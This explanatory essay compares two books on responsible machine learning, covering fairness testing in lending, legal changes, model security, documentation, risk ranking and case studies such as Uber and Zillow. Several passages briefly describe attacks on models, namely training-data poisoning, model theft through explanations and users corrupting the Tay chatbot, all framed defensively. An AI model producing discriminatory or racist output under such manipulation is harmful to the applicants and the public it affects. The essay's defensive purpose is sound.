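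"Responsible Machine Learning" bases its safest repair on the fact that many good models can fit the same data. Developers train many candidate models without demographic information, using different inputs and settings, and discard any that are not accurate enough. They then choose the least discriminatory of the rest. One candidate might approve 49% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, 70 more Black applicants and 20 fewer white applicants would get loans. The best of several hundred candidates may have a high ratio partly by luck, so the bank should test it again on applications that were not used in the search.

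Other repairs carry more legal risk in regulated industries such as lending:

- **Changing the data.** Developers collect more representative records or give some records more weight. Hall, Gill and Cox suggest reweighting mainly for less regulated industries.
- **Changing the training.** The riskiest method keeps race as an input but reduces its influence, so the model still uses race to make decisions. A safer one uses race only during training, to penalize discriminatory patterns. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each applicant's race from the first model's predictions. Training continues until it can't, and the developers then discard the second model.
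- **Changing the predictions.** The bank sends doubtful refusals to a person or adjusts the scores directly. Adjusting scores works without retraining, but regulators may object if the bank treats people with the same finances differently.

Gill and colleagues measured discrimination in their two constrained models of the mortgage data but did not try to repair it. They counted a prediction that a loan would not be high-priced as the favorable outcome. Black borrowers received that prediction at 0.78 times the rate of white borrowers with the constrained trees, and 0.74 times with the explainable network. Women received it at about 0.95 times the rate of men with both models. Predictions counted as correct when they matched what lenders had charged, so a model could score well by reproducing any discrimination in those prices.

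The explainable network had the worse ratio for Black borrowers, but it wrongly flagged 29.5% of those whose loans were not high-priced, compared with 31.5% for the constrained trees. Someone who looked only at the ratio would have picked the trees, which wrongly flagged more of these borrowers. The ratio can also improve without helping anyone. The bank could raise its own from 0.70 to 0.84 by cutting its approval rate for white applicants from 60% to 50% and leaving the rate for Black applicants at 42%. A model with an acceptable ratio can still treat individuals unfairly, so Hall, Gill and Cox also recommend comparing applicants who differ only in their demographics.

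### What US law now requires

In 2020, US regulation clearly supported the search for a less discriminatory model. Lenders had to avoid both disparate treatment, such as using race to refuse someone, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a good business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rules had included it since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center.

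The change may not last. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association on October 29. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

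The four-fifths rule is also in danger. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the employment guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the agency responsible planned to rescind much of the guidelines in November. But the law firm Constangy argues in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that disparate-impact liability will survive them. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

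A lender that skips the test now faces less risk of federal enforcement, but a state could still act against it or a court could restore the old standard. Running the test carries a newer legal risk, because someone might argue that choosing a model by its racial approval rates is itself a use of race. A lender should get legal advice before it begins the search.

### Protecting the model and its data

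An attacker can undo all of this work, for example by altering the training data so that a fair model becomes discriminatory. Hall, Gill and Cox first recommend ordinary defenses. The bank should make users prove who they are and slow its responses to large or unusual requests, which makes the model harder to copy. It should watch for random, duplicate or unrealistic applications. Under the principle of least privilege, all employees, including star data scientists, get only the access their work requires. The bank can also check for unusually favorable predictions for employees and their associates.

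Two further methods protect borrowers' privacy. In federated learning, several banks train a model on their own records and share only the resulting numbers, which a central server combines. Those numbers can still reveal something about borrowers, so the banks need a secure way to combine them. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Its standard form ensures that adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about whether the bank used a particular borrower's data. Developers achieve this by adding random noise, which can reduce accuracy, often most for small groups, so the bank should repeat its discrimination tests afterwards.

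Security can also conflict with openness. Gill and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier to steal a model or extract its training data. The bank can reduce this risk by telling each rejected applicant why it turned her down, without letting strangers request thousands of explanations.

### Language models and agents

The chapter mostly concerns models that take a fixed set of inputs and return a score, but software tests, authentication, monitoring and least privilege also apply to language models and agents. Least privilege matters even more for an agent, because it can move money by mistake. Reproducing a result exactly is harder when a vendor runs the model and can change it, so the bank's decision log should also include the model's instructions.

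Some of the other tests need adapting. For sensitivity analysis, the bank can change only the name in an applicant's letter and see whether the system's recommendation changes. The adverse impact ratio works for decisions the bank can count, such as approvals, but it can't show whether a chatbot gives one group worse advice. A benchmark can't measure a numerical gap between two paragraphs, so it needs something more concrete to compare. For example, the bank can check an agent's proposed payment against the invoice and send any mismatch to a person.

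EBMs and rules such as "higher income never raises the risk" are designed for tabular data. A separate curve for each word in a letter would not be useful, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. A language model can write out reasons for its recommendation, but like other post hoc explanations, these may not reflect how the model reached it. For now, the bank would do better to score loans with an interpretable model and use a language model for jobs whose results a person can easily check, such as finding the settlement date in a creditor's letter.

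## What the 2023 book kept, expanded and added

Much of this technical advice reappears in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, which Hall wrote with James Curtis and Parul Pandey. It continues the subject of "Responsible Machine Learning" but is a new book. Its library record lists a first edition, and Gill and Cox are not among its authors. At 466 pages, it is about seven times as long as the 2020 work. The connection to H2O.ai continued, since Pandey was a principal data scientist there when she discussed the book in Fiddler's *Machine Learning for High Risk Applications with Parul Pandey*.

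### What carried over

Hall, Curtis and Pandey again treat culture and process as seriously as technology. They still borrow from banks' model risk management and recommend interpretable models, benchmark models, least privilege and incident response. This overlap is only weak evidence that they reused the earlier text, because banks and security teams had most of these practices before 2020.

The 2023 book also keeps some details from *Responsible Machine Learning*, such as applying least privilege even to "rockstar" data scientists. It credits its diagram of AI incidents to *What to Do When AI Fails*, so it also draws on Hall's other writing from 2020.

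The shared ideas changed somewhat. Hall, Gill and Cox presented least privilege mainly as a defense against malicious insiders. Hall, Curtis and Pandey also use it to guard against haste. As a release approaches, the power to change the live product passes from data scientists to testers, lawyers or managers. The 2023 book adds worked code examples. According to its table of contents, one alters data to simulate a recession and tests how a model performs, and another chapter explains a chest X-ray classifier.

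### Abuse as a third kind of incident

"Responsible Machine Learning" divided AI incidents into failures and attacks, as Hall and Burt also did in 2020. The 2023 book adds abuse, which means using AI for harmful ends without hacking another AI system. One example is forging payslips with an image generator to get a loan.

This category covers the scams and synthetic sexual imagery missing from the 2020 list. However, most of the book's remedies apply to an organization's own systems. A bank can validate its loan model but not a forger's software, so it can only watch for forgeries and plan a response.

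One incident can belong to more than one category. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and it learned from the racist and sexual messages users sent it. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. Hall, Curtis and Pandey classify the messages as an attack on the training data, but the result was discrimination, which they usually list as a failure.

The 2023 book also counts any outcome that *could* cause harm as an incident, whereas the 2020 report required significant harm. The bank would have had an incident on March 3, when its software first misread a date, even if nobody had applied for a loan that day. The wider definition encourages early action, but it covers so many errors that the bank needs some way to rank them.

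### The self-driving car

"Responsible Machine Learning" devoted two sentences to a self-driving car that was unprepared for jaywalking and killed a person, as an example of a bug that specialized testing should find. The 2023 book expanded this into a full case study, with sections on the aftermath, the unprepared legal system and the lessons.

The car was an Uber test vehicle that hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, according to WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking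 Pedestrian* (2019). The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down toward her phone.

A test with simulated jaywalkers might have exposed the software fault, but the company had other problems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Visual Expert, a website that disputes the board's conclusions, lists these factors and cites research in which people became less vigilant after even short periods of monitoring automated vehicles. This research agrees with the evidence on human reviewers of AI advice. The longer case study fits the book's argument, in O'Reilly's *Debugging Machine Learning Systems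 for Safety and Performance*, that technical tests work best alongside a good culture and sound procedures.

### A template for documentation

Hall, Curtis and Pandey turned the 2020 report's list of records into a template, drawing on banking practice and the annexes to the European Union's AI Act. Developers fill it in as they work. The last column shows what the bank might write.

| Part | Main entries | Example at the bank |
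|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Developers, revisions, purpose, intended users, possible harms | The model is for personal loans, not mortgages |
| Development data | Sources, meaning of each column, privacy, preprocessing | An outside supplier provides settlement dates in one fixed format |
| Model | Training method, specification, performance | The model is an EBM, with its accuracy on past loans |
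| Testing | Tests and repairs for quality, discrimination and security | Nobody has tested unreadable dates |
| Deployment | Monitoring, dependencies, appeals, audits, changes, incident plans | The supplier must announce any change of format |
| References | Research that supports the method | Papers on EBMs |

The data, model and testing parts each have an entry for assumptions and limitations. A reviewer who sees a blank entry can tell that someone may have skipped a step. If the bank had listed "one fixed format" under assumptions, a validator might have asked what would happen if the format changed.

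A developer can also fill in every box without thinking, and the document may run to hundreds of pages. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) describes readers with different needs. Technical staff want to know a dataset's strengths and risks, while compliance teams want to know whether a use is allowed. A bank could keep the full document for validators and write a two-page summary for managers. For smaller organizations, the authors suggest shorter formats such as model cards.

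### Ranking systems by risk

The bank needs a list of its systems before it can rank them. This list, called a model inventory, records which systems are in use, how many people they affect and who is responsible for each. If the inventory also includes data suppliers, the bank can quickly find every other model that receives the faulty dates.

The book then ranks systems by materiality, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the loan model has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a marketing model has a 20% chance of causing a $50,000 loss:

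loan model: 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

marketing model: 0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000

The loan model ranks higher although it is less likely to fail, so it goes into the top tier and gets the most human review. The marketing model may need only light checks. The same arithmetic can help the bank decide what to spend. If a $30,000 outside review would halve either model's chance of failure, it would save an expected $50,000 on the loan model but only $5,000 on the marketing model.

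These results depend heavily on guesses. If the true chance of the $5 million loss is 0.2%, the two models tie. Multiplying probability by loss also gives the same result for a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million as for a 2% chance of losing $5 million, though only the larger loss might bankrupt the bank.

Harm to other people is even harder to include. If the bank loses $300 in profit on each of the 90 applicants it wrongly refused because of the date error, it loses $27,000, but one of those applicants may have lost a home or turned to a far more expensive lender. The bank could put a dollar value on such harms, but if it guessed too low, they would have almost no effect on the ranking. It is safer to rate financial loss and harm to people separately and put each system in the higher of its two tiers.

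An impact assessment, a written forecast of the harm a system could do, can supply part of the second rating. Hall, Curtis and Pandey warn that teams assessing their own work will be tempted to play the harm down. They recommend independent assessors and repeat assessments when a system changes. They also point out that an impact assessment does not measure likelihood, so the bank still has to estimate how often each harm would occur.

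Another check is double programming, in which one person writes the same algorithm in two very different languages and investigates any difference in the results. The authors also describe two experts writing it separately, which they call pair programming, although that term usually means two people working together on the same code. For example, one version of the bank's software might treat an unreadable date as an unpaid debt while the other stops with an error. The difference would reveal the fault, but only if someone tests both versions with an unreadable date.

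These practices predate the 2023 book. Hall and Burt recommended inventories and materiality in 2020, impact assessments were already common in data privacy, and some leading ML organizations already implemented algorithms twice.

### Forecasting failures and the NIST framework

The book's methods for forecasting failures are more plausibly new. One is to search the AI Incident Database for systems like the one a team is planning. The authors consider past harm from a similar system one of the strongest signs that the new one could cause harm too. But the database mostly covers failures that became public, so finding no match is only weak reassurance.

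The other method comes from *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, a workshop paper published shortly after the 2020 report. A team asks who a system could harm, what those people could lose, and when and how it could happen. The team also questions any assumption that the system will only do good. For the loan model, "who" could include an applicant's children, who never use the system, and "when" could include the day a supplier changes its files. Forecasting harms is only the first step. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for assessing the risk of each hazard and safeguarding against it.

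The clearest addition is the book's alignment with the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. The framework has 72 subcategories grouped under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's context and possible effects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions about the risks. A table that accompanies the book matches its sections to the subcategories. It links the section on organizational accountability to 19 of them and the section on pair and double programming to three.

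Pandey told Fiddler that the matching gives people who know the framework practical steps and lets people who don't know it learn what it covers. The matching is the authors' own judgment, not NIST's endorsement. Hall also had an interest in the framework because, according to his O'Reilly biography, he did research in support of it.

Under the framework, organizations should also record non-monetary costs, which a ranking by dollars leaves out. They should consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, which "Responsible Machine Learning" gave little attention.

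### How much can Zillow teach?

Hall, Curtis and Pandey apply their advice to Zillow, a US property company that began buying homes to resell in 2018. At first, local agents priced each home, Zillow combined their figure with its algorithm's estimate, and a team of experts then vetted the offer. Much of their account comes from Bloomberg, which reported that Zillow later phased out the experts to make offers faster.

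In early 2021 Zillow's algorithm failed to keep up with rapidly rising home prices. The company made its offers more attractive and was soon buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter, more than its staff and contractors could handle. It stopped making offers in October, and in November it announced a write-down of over $500 million and about 2,000 layoffs, a quarter of its workforce.

The authors conclude that sidelining human review was "probably a factor", which is reasonable because an expert checking each offer could have caught an excessive one. But an algorithm that lags behind a rising market should produce offers that are too low, and the trouble grew after people at Zillow intervened to raise them. The company needed reviewers who could object to a bad price without having to meet a target for buying homes, since human involvement alone would not have protected it.

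*Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* suggests that Zillow should have asked what it would cost to overpay by 2% for six months. At an average price of $350,000 and 10,000 homes a quarter, Zillow would spend $7 billion in that time, and overpaying by 2% would cost $140 million. To lose $500 million, it would have to overpay by about 7%, or make smaller errors and also face repair delays and falling resale prices. The forecast would have shown managers the danger of buying so quickly, but not how much of the actual loss came from bad pricing.

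The authors can't show this either. They acknowledge that they don't know how Zillow governed its models, and that the causes were hard to separate from the pandemic, labor shortages and an overheated market. Pandey said in the Fiddler interview that it could have happened to any company. A fair test would compare Zillow with buyers in the same cities who kept their experts, or compare Zillow's own offers with and without expert review.

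The authors go too far when they later write that the Zillow case "looks like a $30 billion AI incident". That figure is the fall in Zillow's stock market value over roughly a year, and they had already warned that the home-buying business did not explain all of it. The $500 million write-down is a much better measure of the loss, but it doesn't measure what weak oversight cost.

### What has become law and what has dated

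NIST's framework is still voluntary. In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that follows the profile or another recognized framework may have a defense if its own review uncovers a violation. In July 2025, the White House called on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The version that the book follows has a category on workforce diversity, so the book's tables may not match later editions of the framework.

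Hall, Curtis and Pandey discussed the EU's AI Act as a proposal. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it legally requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including most that score people's creditworthiness. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it, so lenders in Europe should check when it now applies. New York City began enforcing its bias audit requirement for automated hiring tools in July 2023. The authors had warned that audits without clear professional standards could certify harmful systems.

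Other advice in "Responsible Machine Learning" is out of date. The report recommends the 21 pages of SR 11-7 as a quick education in managing ML risk, but US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. It also recommends keeping humans involved in high-risk decisions because AI is "not smarter than humans yet". AI now outperforms experts at many tasks, so a better reason is that people sometimes know things the model does not. Pandey gave the example of a local agent who knows what someone is about to build across the street from a house.
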